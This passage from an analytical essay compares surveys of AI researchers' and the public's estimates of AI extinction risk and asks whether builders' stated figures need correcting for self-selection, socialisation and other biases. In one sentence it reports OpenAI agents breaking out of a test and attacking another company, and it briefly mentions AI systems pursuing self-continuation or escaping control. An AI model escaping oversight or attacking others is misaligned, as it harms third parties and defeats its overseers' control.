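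His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats, although researchers did not find the same effect in mice. To decide which animal was the better model for people, researchers compared how the three species process the poison, which happens in two phases. The first phase is similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice make the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Researchers also found that the processed poison binds to DNA in rats' liver cells, and they linked it to a particular mutation that also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model, without having to give anyone the poison.

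*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) adds that comparing the groups at one late step can be enough if every effect has to pass through that step. If the effect reaches it in both groups, earlier differences evidently didn't block it.

In a rough chain for practitioners, a person decides to join a field, absorbs colleagues' views, gains experience of the hazard, forms a belief about the danger and reports it to a researcher. Nuclear and AI companies both employ highly educated technical staff, so comparing their schooling would tell us little. The two groups are much more likely to differ in who joins and in what experience of the hazard they gain.

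The last observable step in the chain is the belief people report. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is far from the "very small" risk that most Swedish nuclear experts reported. One person's figure is weak evidence about a workforce, and the two answers concern different harms. But if figures like his were typical of AI builders, an earlier step in the chain would probably have to differ too.

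Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two groups can differ, and all three could matter here:

- How much of a cause is present. Reducing class sizes helps pupils more where teachers are better, so the same policy has a smaller effect where good teachers are scarce. In the same way, AI companies might employ more or fewer people who joined because they were unafraid.
- How a cause works. Extra lessons may help pupils in one place and lower their results in another, where classmates stigmatise those who need help. Hiring by belief could likewise lower the average estimate in one industry and raise it in another.
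- Whether the causal link exists at all. Habituation, in which perceived risk falls with repeated exposure that does no harm, can't affect people who have never been exposed to the hazard.

Khosrowi also identifies a limit to Steel's method. The aflatoxin case involved explaining an effect that had already occurred, which is easier than predicting one that hasn't. People had already eaten the poison and some had developed liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer by itself, so the question was how much of the cancer was due to the poison. But if nobody has ever given out mosquito nets in a region, no statistics from that region will show whether people there would hang them over their beds or use them for fishing.

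AI builders have given risk estimates, but nobody has observed the error in them. Steel's method is therefore better suited to explaining why builders gave those estimates than to showing how wrong the estimates are.

Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do with the mosquito nets. He admits that people may be overconfident about their own behaviour or have reasons to mislead, and mentions asking about other people's behaviour instead as one precaution. Researchers could similarly ask builders at AI companies why their colleagues joined, who left, and what happens to someone who speaks up about danger. The answers would indicate whether a cause is present and which way it works, but not how large its effect is.

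### Six possible causes of the gap

Sjöberg, who ran the Swedish surveys of nuclear experts, has discussed several explanations for why experts rate risks lower than the public does. For each explanation, the table shows under what condition it would affect AI builders in the same way and the direction of the error it would produce.

| Cause | How it lowers practitioners' ratings | Condition it needs among AI builders | Predicted error in builders' estimates |
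|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Frightened people avoid the field or leave it | Worried people stay away from AI companies or leave sooner | Too low (too high if worry attracts people) |
| Socialisation and career interest | Newcomers pick up their colleagues' calm, and their careers depend on the technology | Colleagues are calm, or alarm damages a career | Too low (too high if colleagues are alarmed and reward alarm) |
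| Control and familiarity | A hazard feels manageable after years without harm | Builders have worked with the dangerous systems themselves and feel able to stop them | Too low for familiar hazards, no prediction for unfamiliar ones |
| Professional role | People who make a technology work think less about how it fails | The builder develops models instead of looking for their faults | Too low for developers, possibly too high for safety researchers |
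| Trust | Practitioners trust the people who manage and regulate the technology | Builders trust everyone likely to control dangerous AI, including competitors | Too low if they trust too much, too high if they trust too little |
| Different definitions of risk | Practitioners think of probability, the public of the worst outcome | The question leaves "risk" undefined | None |

Self-selection, in which people enter or leave a field partly because of what they already believe about its risks, can raise or lower the field's average risk estimate without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that, among equally well-informed graduates, half put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent and half at 20 per cent, an average of 11. If a company hires 50 of the calm graduates and 25 of the worried ones, its recruits' average is 8 per cent. If it hires 25 calm and 50 worried graduates, the average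 is 14. Because all the graduates are equally well informed, the difference from 11 comes from hiring alone in both cases.

Socialisation, in which people's beliefs shift towards those of their profession or employer after they join, usually appears alongside career interest, but the two could have opposite effects at an AI company. An engineer who owns shares has a financial reason to think the product is safe. If her colleagues talk about extinction, socialisation would push her estimate of the risk up while her financial interest pushed it down.

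Surveying people on their first day at work and again three years later could separate self-selection from socialisation, because the effects of self-selection would be present on the first day and those of socialisation would appear only later.

Findings about professional role are hard to apply to AI safety researchers. Toxicologists also look for harm, yet they rated chemicals as less risky than the public did, so safety researchers' jobs may not offset the other causes of lower perceived risk. Their jobs might still make them more worried than AI developers, but that compares them with colleagues, not the public.

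Trust depends on whom the question is about. Someone can believe that her own company will be careful and a rival will not, as Samuel Marks's worry about "less responsible" competitors suggests. She could then underestimate the risk from her own company's models while overestimating the risk from AI as a whole.

Of the possible explanations for the expert–public gap, different definitions of risk would do the most damage to premise 2. If practitioners rate how likely an accident is and the public rates how terrible it would be, the two groups may agree about every fact, and part of the gap would not be an error to correct. An estimate like Hubinger's, which specifies the harm and the period, largely avoids this problem, but a probability of "doom" with no stated harm or period does not.

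### Correcting a stated 10 per cent

Anyone who thinks that builders understate or overstate the risk can express the size of the error as a single number, an understatement factor k. It is easiest to apply to odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying probabilities directly can give nonsense, since three times 40 per cent is 120 per cent. The correction is

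corrected odds = k × stated odds.

If p is the stated probability, the corrected probability is kp / (1 − p + kp). A k above 1 means that builders understate the risk, and a k below 1 means that they overstate it. For a builder who says 10 per cent:

| k | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1/3 | 1 to 27 | about 3.6% |

These values of k are illustrative. Nobody has measured k for AI builders.

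The formula also shows how the conclusion can fail. Suppose that financial interest leads builders to state half the odds they otherwise would, which calls for a correction factor of 2, and that the companies attract people who state three times the odds that equally informed outsiders would, which calls for a factor of 1/3. If the two effects are independent, k is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and the corrected estimate is about 6.9 per cent. Premise 3 is true in this example, since the bias from the older fields is present at AI companies, but raising the estimate would still be a mistake.

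A builder may already have made the correction. An engineer might first estimate the risk at 3.6 per cent, then triple the odds and report 10 per cent because she knows that people grow relaxed about their own work. An outsider who triples the odds again gets 25 per cent and corrects the same bias twice. The outsider can only find this out by asking her how she reached her number.

Estimating k requires past cases in which practitioners stated a probability and somebody recorded the outcome. For example, if engineers gave each of 100 components a 10 per cent chance of failure and 25 failed, k would be 3 for that group.

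Nobody can calculate k from rating-scale surveys, because no formula converts an average rating, such as the Canadian experts' 2.68 out of 4, into odds.

Even if we could convert the ratings, we could only use them to compare practitioners with the public. Suppose the public overstates the odds of some accident tenfold and practitioners overstate them fivefold. Practitioners would give lower ratings than the public, as premise 1 says, and the right k for them would be 1/5.

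k varies widely across studies that compare stated probabilities with outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained some figure, such as the population of a country. The true figure should have fallen outside the range 2 per cent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 per cent of the time. That gives a k of at least 16 for the chance that the figure falls outside the range, and a k of 16 would turn a builder's 10 per cent into 64 per cent.

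In the same review, weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were surprised about as often as they expected to be, so their k was close to 1. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and quick feedback. AI builders forecasting extinction get neither, so a k of 1 isn't a sensible figure for them. A k of 16 isn't either, because the people guessing populations had no stake in the answer and no special knowledge of it.

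## How AI researchers' risk ratings compare with the public's

The argument for raising the builders' estimates assumes that practitioners rate the hazards of their own work lower than outsiders do. We can test that directly for AI, because several teams have put the same questions to AI researchers and to the public. AI researchers are far more positive about the technology, but it is harder to say whether they also think it less dangerous. In the available polls on extinction, the two groups answered different questions.

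### Benefits against risks

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to a preprint archive. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the replies. The team took some of its questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public.

| Answer | AI researchers | UK public |
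|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

About 15 per cent of the public gave neither of the first two answers, compared with 4 per cent of the researchers. Among the rest, 33 per cent of the public and 9 per cent of the researchers think the risks outweigh the benefits, a slightly wider gap. Sex can't explain much of the gap either. Men made up 81 per cent of the researchers, and for that alone to produce a 19-point gap, women would have to be about 60 points more likely than men to think the risks outweigh the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely because their researchers worked in 92 countries, but UK-based researchers did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue.

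Asking people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks does not measure perceived risk alone. A researcher who expects AI to cure most diseases and also fears a terrible accident may give the same answer as one who thinks AI is harmless. The last row of the table suggests that much of the gap between researchers and the public comes from different views of the benefits. More than a third of the public, but hardly any researchers, saw no way AI could improve people's lives.

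The two groups gave much more similar answers when asked about harms. Asked to pick AI's possible negative effects from a list, both most often chose disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among the researchers. Similar rankings don't establish that the groups are equally concerned, because Canadian toxicologists and the Canadian public also ranked hazards similarly, but the toxicologists rated them lower. On average, the AI researchers cared less than the British public about whether an AI system can explain its decisions.

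Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) came closer to measuring perceived risk separately. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a public sample into five types by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The scientists were much more likely than the public to be "positive" (20.6 per cent against 4.4) and less likely to be "sceptical" (9.5 against 25.3). But they were also about twice as likely to be "ambivalent" (40.9 against 21.2), which Bao and colleagues define as seeing both high risks and high benefits.

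If the sceptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, then the sceptics and the ambivalent together make up everyone who sees high risks: 50.4 per cent of the scientists and 46.5 per cent of the public. On this reading, scientists and the public differ a great deal over AI's benefits but hardly at all over whether it is dangerous. In Sweden, by contrast, very few nuclear experts rated the risk above "very small".

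In 2024, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed over 5,000 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were significantly more hopeful about AI's effect on medical care, education and the economy. Both groups still wanted more regulation, which would be surprising if the experts saw little to worry about.

Loakman and Lin also ran their own survey in 2025, with 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public. They found the widest gap of all, with 83 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of the practitioners saying that AI's present effect on society was negative. For the long term, the figures were 77 and 51 per cent, although the rise among practitioners represents only about four people.

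Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires. Their public sample was therefore not representative of any country, and it was much more hostile to AI than the one the Office for National Statistics had surveyed two years earlier. The 37-point gap between practitioners and the public is still too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Thirty per cent of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from the rest of the public's.

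So the premise holds for AI in the sense that practitioners think better of their technology than the public does. The evidence on perceived risk is mixed, and the Bao figures suggest little or no gap. This distinction matters for correcting the builders' views, because someone who is too optimistic about AI's benefits may still be right about its dangers.

### Who worries more within the field

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at disagreement among the experts themselves. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with a graduate-level or professional background in machine learning and asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. Then he asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were:

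| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first statement is close to perceived risk and the second to perceived control. Safety researchers differed sharply from everyone else on both, but they made up only 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people. There may have been only seven, since all of their averages are exact sevenths. Most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The difference between academics and people in industry is small enough that it could be due to chance.

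Respondents who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

This looks like the reverse of the nuclear and toxicology surveys, in which specialists were less worried than the public. Across the older fields, knowledge of a hazard was only weakly linked to perceived risk.

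A nuclear engineer's expertise covers both how a reactor runs and how it might fail. In AI, though, these two kinds of knowledge are partly separate, and a person can be very good at training models without having read anything about how a future one might escape control. Someone who thinks the builders' risk ratings should be higher could therefore argue that AI engineers who ignore safety research are the real counterparts of the calm nuclear experts, and that the people who have studied the danger are the ones to believe.

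Familiarity with AI safety research may be a result of worry rather than a cause of it. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the fear is silly. To tell the two explanations apart, it would help to know whether machine-learning researchers become more worried after studying safety research for some other reason, such as a compulsory course.

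O'Donovan and colleagues expected yet another pattern, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", in which the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away because they see problems that others don't. They think their results fit, and they found a wide range of worries. But that range doesn't show that any individual is unsure, since a field of confident optimists and confident pessimists would also give varied answers.

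Researchers' views differed by employer much less in the London survey than they did among toxicologists. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. None of them named environmental harm as their greatest worry, compared with 2 per cent of researchers in universities and research organisations, but they worried more about jobs (9 per cent against 7) and hype (7 against 4). People in all sectors were about equally likely to think that the public doesn't understand the potential risks. O'Donovan and colleagues counted any firm as industry, so a researcher at a small medical software company is in the same group as one at OpenAI.

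### Estimates of extinction

Ratings of AI in general are a poor measure of how likely people think extinction is, since a person can have a low opinion of AI's effect on customer service without expecting AI to cause extinction. Most of the available probability estimates from AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016.

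In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave a median chance of 5 per cent that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and 20 per cent that it would turn out extremely good. AI Impacts later asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was again 5 per cent.

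The next round, in December 2024, produced a higher figure. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the 1,489 answers to the extinction question had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

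The doubling of the median may reflect only a small change in opinion. People favour round numbers, so many answer 5 or 10 per cent and few answer in between, and a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 45 say less than 5 per cent, 10 say exactly 5 and 45 say 10 or more. The median is 5. If six of the people who said 5 now say 10, the median becomes 10, although the other 94 have not changed their answers.

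The spread of the researchers' answers is more informative than the middle. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of them said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. In odds, those figures (1 to 99 and 1 to 3) differ by a factor of 33. A critic might correct a builder's estimate by a factor of about three, which is small by comparison. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to defer to.

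Campaigners usually quote only the median and tend to leave out the question's wording. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, gives the researchers' view as about "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. It had no deadline, whereas Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate was for the next decade.

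People who work on existential risk give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered questions before a summit and agreed to have their answers made public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34. The question did not restrict the cause to AI, so part of the figure may reflect pandemics or nuclear war. The typical safety leader was about as worried as the most worried quarter of AI researchers. Because the respondents were an invited group of people who care about extinction, their answers reflect the views of that community and can't be generalised to the wider field.

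More recent surveys of researchers are small. In October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI. Just over four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 per cent or more, as reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* That is slightly below the half who gave 10 per cent or more in AI Impacts' survey. The Cybernews survey came three months after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, but its results give no sign that that summer's events badly frightened AI researchers. The comparison is rough, because the margin of error with 103 people is about ten points and Cybernews's figure is for "catastrophe" rather than "extinction".

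The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control from AI before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability between 60 and 80 per cent, others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. A survey that reports only a median probability would leave out the third group's view.

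Estimates are higher when the definition of a catastrophe is broader. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, an amount a bad hurricane can cause. The experts put 18 of the risks above a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual, and five above 10 per cent with practical precautions in place.

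### The dispute over AI Impacts' method

The most obvious criticism is that the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't. About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and about a tenth did in its next survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarises the 2023 results, argued that many AI researchers aren't very worried, and that these researchers were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

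AI Impacts looked for nonresponse bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the make-up of the sample, but the check could only compare traits known for people who did not respond, and nobody knows how worried they were. Two equally senior researchers in the same country could still differ in whether they open an email about the future of AI.

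Researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more made up about half of the replies in December 2024. If they were twice as likely to reply as other researchers, they would be about a third of the field, and if they were five times as likely, about a sixth. The median for the whole field could therefore be well below 10 per cent, but the response bias would have to be enormous for the worried researchers to be only a tiny minority.

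Surveys on the other side of the argument also had low response rates. Bao and colleagues had a response rate of 8 per cent and Field had 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 replies they analysed are only 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. They acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative. If non-response is a reason to dismiss AI Impacts' 10 per cent figure, it is also a reason to distrust the London team's 87 per cent.

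A second group of critics objects to the survey's question about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way steers attention towards it, and links the survey's concerns to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. O'Donovan and colleagues note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and they object to treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future. They argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

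The criticism about hidden division applies more to the headline than to the data, since the answers range from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The criticism about privileged access is stronger, because publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't qualify anyone to forecast the fate of humanity. But comparing perceived risk requires only knowing what researchers believe, not whether they are right.

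Grace replied in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey was. She partly blamed the brief description of methods that accompanied the 2022 results.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use, 9.9 for misuse and 8.8 for misinformation. They see this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term and speculative risks. However, they counted several related worries separately, including alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these four make up at most 12 per cent of answers, since one answer could fall into more than one category.

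The larger difficulty is that a person's greatest worry is different from the probability they give the worst outcome. Someone who puts extinction at 10 per cent thinks it probably won't happen, and may well be more bothered by the fake videos they see every day. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9 per cent of respondents named malicious use by humans as the main danger of the next decade, yet more than four in ten of the same respondents gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The 3 per cent and the median of 10 per cent can therefore both be accurate.

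Neither method is well suited to tracking change, because researchers keep changing the questions. One of the few they have repeated is whether the field should prioritise AI safety more. In 2016, 47 per cent of machine-learning researchers thought so, and in a later survey 68 per cent did, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The later survey included making systems more robust and trustworthy in its definition of safety, so a researcher who did not fear human extinction could easily agree.

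### What the public thinks about the same risks

In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Comparing this figure with the researchers' median of 10 per cent does not establish a large gap between experts and the public, because YouGov had respondents choose from verbal descriptions of likelihood, while AI Impacts asked for a numerical probability.

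The comparison depends on what people mean by "somewhat likely". If they mean more than an even chance, the gap is very large, with over half of the public above 50 per cent and three-quarters of the researchers at 25 per cent or below. If some people call a 10 per cent chance of annihilation "somewhat likely" because that is a lot for such an outcome, the two groups could be close, since about half of the researchers gave 10 per cent or more, a similar share to the public's 53 per cent. The first reading is more natural and would support the premise that practitioners rate the hazard lower. A pollster could settle the matter by putting AI Impacts' question to the public word for word.

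Of the recent questions put to researchers and the public, those about the speed of AI development are the most similar. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll, published in October 2026, in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent wanted it faster. In the same month, nearly 40 per cent of the Cybernews researchers wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 per cent wanted to pause it, and a quarter preferred the current pace.

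Together, about 55 per cent of the researchers wanted less speed, nine points fewer than the public. With only 103 researchers, that difference could be due to chance. The questions also differ, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it down, perhaps fearing that another country would take the lead. Still, these answers don't suggest that researchers are far more relaxed than the public about where AI is heading. Almost half of the researchers (48.5 per cent) expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Many of them seem to combine high hopes with high perceived risk, like the ambivalent scientists in Bao and colleagues' study.

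### Who the surveys reached

Most of these surveys reached people who publish papers, and some reached mainly people with a strong interest in the subject.

| Survey | Who answered |
|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, 77% of them in universities or research organisations |
| Bao and colleagues, published 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists who had published papers |
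| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 AI experts in the United States |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | 76 academics and industry professionals, mostly in Europe |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 people in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from leading AI conferences and journals |
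| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 272 international AI experts |
| Pre-summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 published AI researchers |
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 Nordic researchers and experts |

None of these surveys is a representative survey of frontier AI builders. Some builders will have answered, because staff at frontier companies publish papers, but the published results don't separate them from the other respondents. The industry groups are a poor substitute because they mix frontier companies with other kinds of firms, and companies that keep their research secret have fewer published authors to invite.

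The closest thing to direct evidence is a set of 22 interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade had released 12 of them when Smartmania described the project. Several interviewees spoke openly about extinction, and two put its probability at 10 per cent or higher. Palisade says the group is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to agree to take part, and safety teams were over-represented.

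The interviews can't show what the median engineer at these companies thinks. A survey of about 400 randomly chosen staff could estimate, to within five percentage points, the share who put the probability of extinction above 10 per cent, if most of them replied and trusted the pollster to keep their answers anonymous. The companies would have to allow it. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to obtain as companies come to dominate AI research, because companies have an interest in secrecy.

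## People who joined AI companies because they feared AI

We have no survey of frontier AI builders, so the evidence about them is mostly what individuals have said and done. Some of it suggests that they differ from workers in the older fields. Someone who is terrified of chemicals probably won't apply to a chemical company, but several founders of AI companies, before they had much AI to sell, warned that it might destroy humanity, and other worried people followed them. If such people are common at the companies, self-selection has raised the builders' average estimate of the risk, whereas it probably lowered the average in nuclear and chemical work.

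This claim is partly guesswork for the older fields, because the toxicology surveys can't separate the effects of hiring from what happens afterwards. For AI, it needs evidence that some builders were already unusually worried when they joined, and that there were enough of them to matter.

### What the founders said

In 2011, about a year after DeepMind began, its co-founder Shane Legg gave a written interview on the forum LessWrong. He put the chance that humanity would die out within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

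Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI that December with Elon Musk and others. Musk had already compared AI research to summoning a demon. Dario Amodei's early writing was more restrained. In 2016 he and Chris Olah, who later founded Anthropic with him, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with several others. The paper was about accidents in machine-learning systems and mostly did not discuss extinction. Anthropic began in 2021, when seven employees left OpenAI because they thought its leadership was putting market share ahead of safety, according to Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*.

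Critics' claim that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations does not easily explain the earliest of these remarks. In 2011 DeepMind was a tiny firm with nothing to sell, and warning that its research might kill everyone was not an obvious way to attract investors. Altman's blog post is weaker evidence against the claim because he started a company in the field ten months later.

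Not every company began this way. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for about a decade, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. Even at Anthropic, the founders' motives are weak evidence of why today's staff joined. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least 82 per cent of the 5,300 therefore joined in 2025 or 2026, when AI was a famous and very well-paid industry that attracted people for ordinary reasons.

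### Career advice and job interviews

Worried people also had encouragement to apply. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, has long treated AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) called it natural for readers who share that concern to wonder whether to work at the companies building the most capable systems, but warned that many of the considerations were still highly debated. Chemical companies in the 1980s had no comparable supply of applicants drawn to them by worry about chemicals.

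Some people in the same circles thought this was a mistake. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what the movement had got wrong. There was no consensus, but one of the more common answers was that the movement had supported the leading companies and so contributed to a race between them. The sample was small, and everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

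*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against joining AI companies. A commenter asked whether, if worried people refuse these jobs, we should want the companies to fill them with less worried people. Such refusals would also make the builders' risk estimates harder to interpret. If every worried person refused, the safety teams would be less worried, and an outsider surveying them would conclude that the danger had fallen when only the hiring had changed.

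Companies can also select for worry when they hire. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) describes a question about safety and money in Anthropic's interviews. Some applicants recall being asked about the share price crashing, while others recall a question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. One anonymous writer on the workplace site Blind told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees told Axios that interviews did not previously include the question.

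The interview question filters for people who say they would give up money for safety. Such people probably worry more about AI on average, but the question doesn't measure how likely they think a disaster is. A candidate who has read about the question can also prepare the right answer.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has conducted long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading AI companies. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that they had mixed motives for building advanced AI, including optimism about humanity's future, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and a wish to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass". A few seemed to prefer a future in which machines were in charge. Fear of extinction was not among the main motives, although almost all of her interviewees were worried about jobs.

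Sun also thinks that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley and discourages impressionable young people from doing safety work. She believes this affects technical safety research less than other cautious work. If she is right, the companies now recruit both people who are worried about AI and people who want to avoid looking worried, and nobody has published the relative sizes of the two groups.

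### The people who have spoken up

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. According to Axios, he wrote that AI's builders sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the decade ends. That claim covers thousands of people, and he also described differences between the two companies' staff. Nolan reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the danger but are trying to build the technology first because they don't trust any rival to be as responsible.

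Coxon may not have known Anthropic's staff well. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Hospodářské noviny's *Týden s technologiemi* puts Coxon's time at Anthropic at three months. On either account he spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so his description of OpenAI's staff draws on much more experience than his description of Anthropic's. Bremmer's objection also doesn't weaken the replies from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead research teams at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and gave his figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade, and Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years.

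Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible and express more fear in private, which counts against the marketing theory. If he is right, the risk figures they give publicly are lower than what they believe.

This would also help explain why Marks thinks senior staff worry more, while other employees call executives out of touch. Some people who spoke to Mills feared executives would choose profits over safety. An executive can be frightened in private, guarded in public and still decide to release a model, and staff who see only the decision will think the executive isn't worried. The staff's complaint would then be about risk acceptance, while Marks was describing perceived risk.

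Seniority may also correlate with worry simply because senior people joined earlier. In 2021 it was unusual for an engineer to choose a small safety-minded start-up over a large technology company, but by 2026 jobs at Anthropic were highly sought after. If early hires were more often motivated by fear of AI, long-serving staff would be more worried than recent hires even if nobody learned anything frightening on the job. Comparing people of different ranks who joined in the same year would show whether seniority itself makes a difference, for example because senior staff see more of the unreleased models.

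Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but its sample leans towards safety teams and its own contacts. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or perhaps kill everyone.

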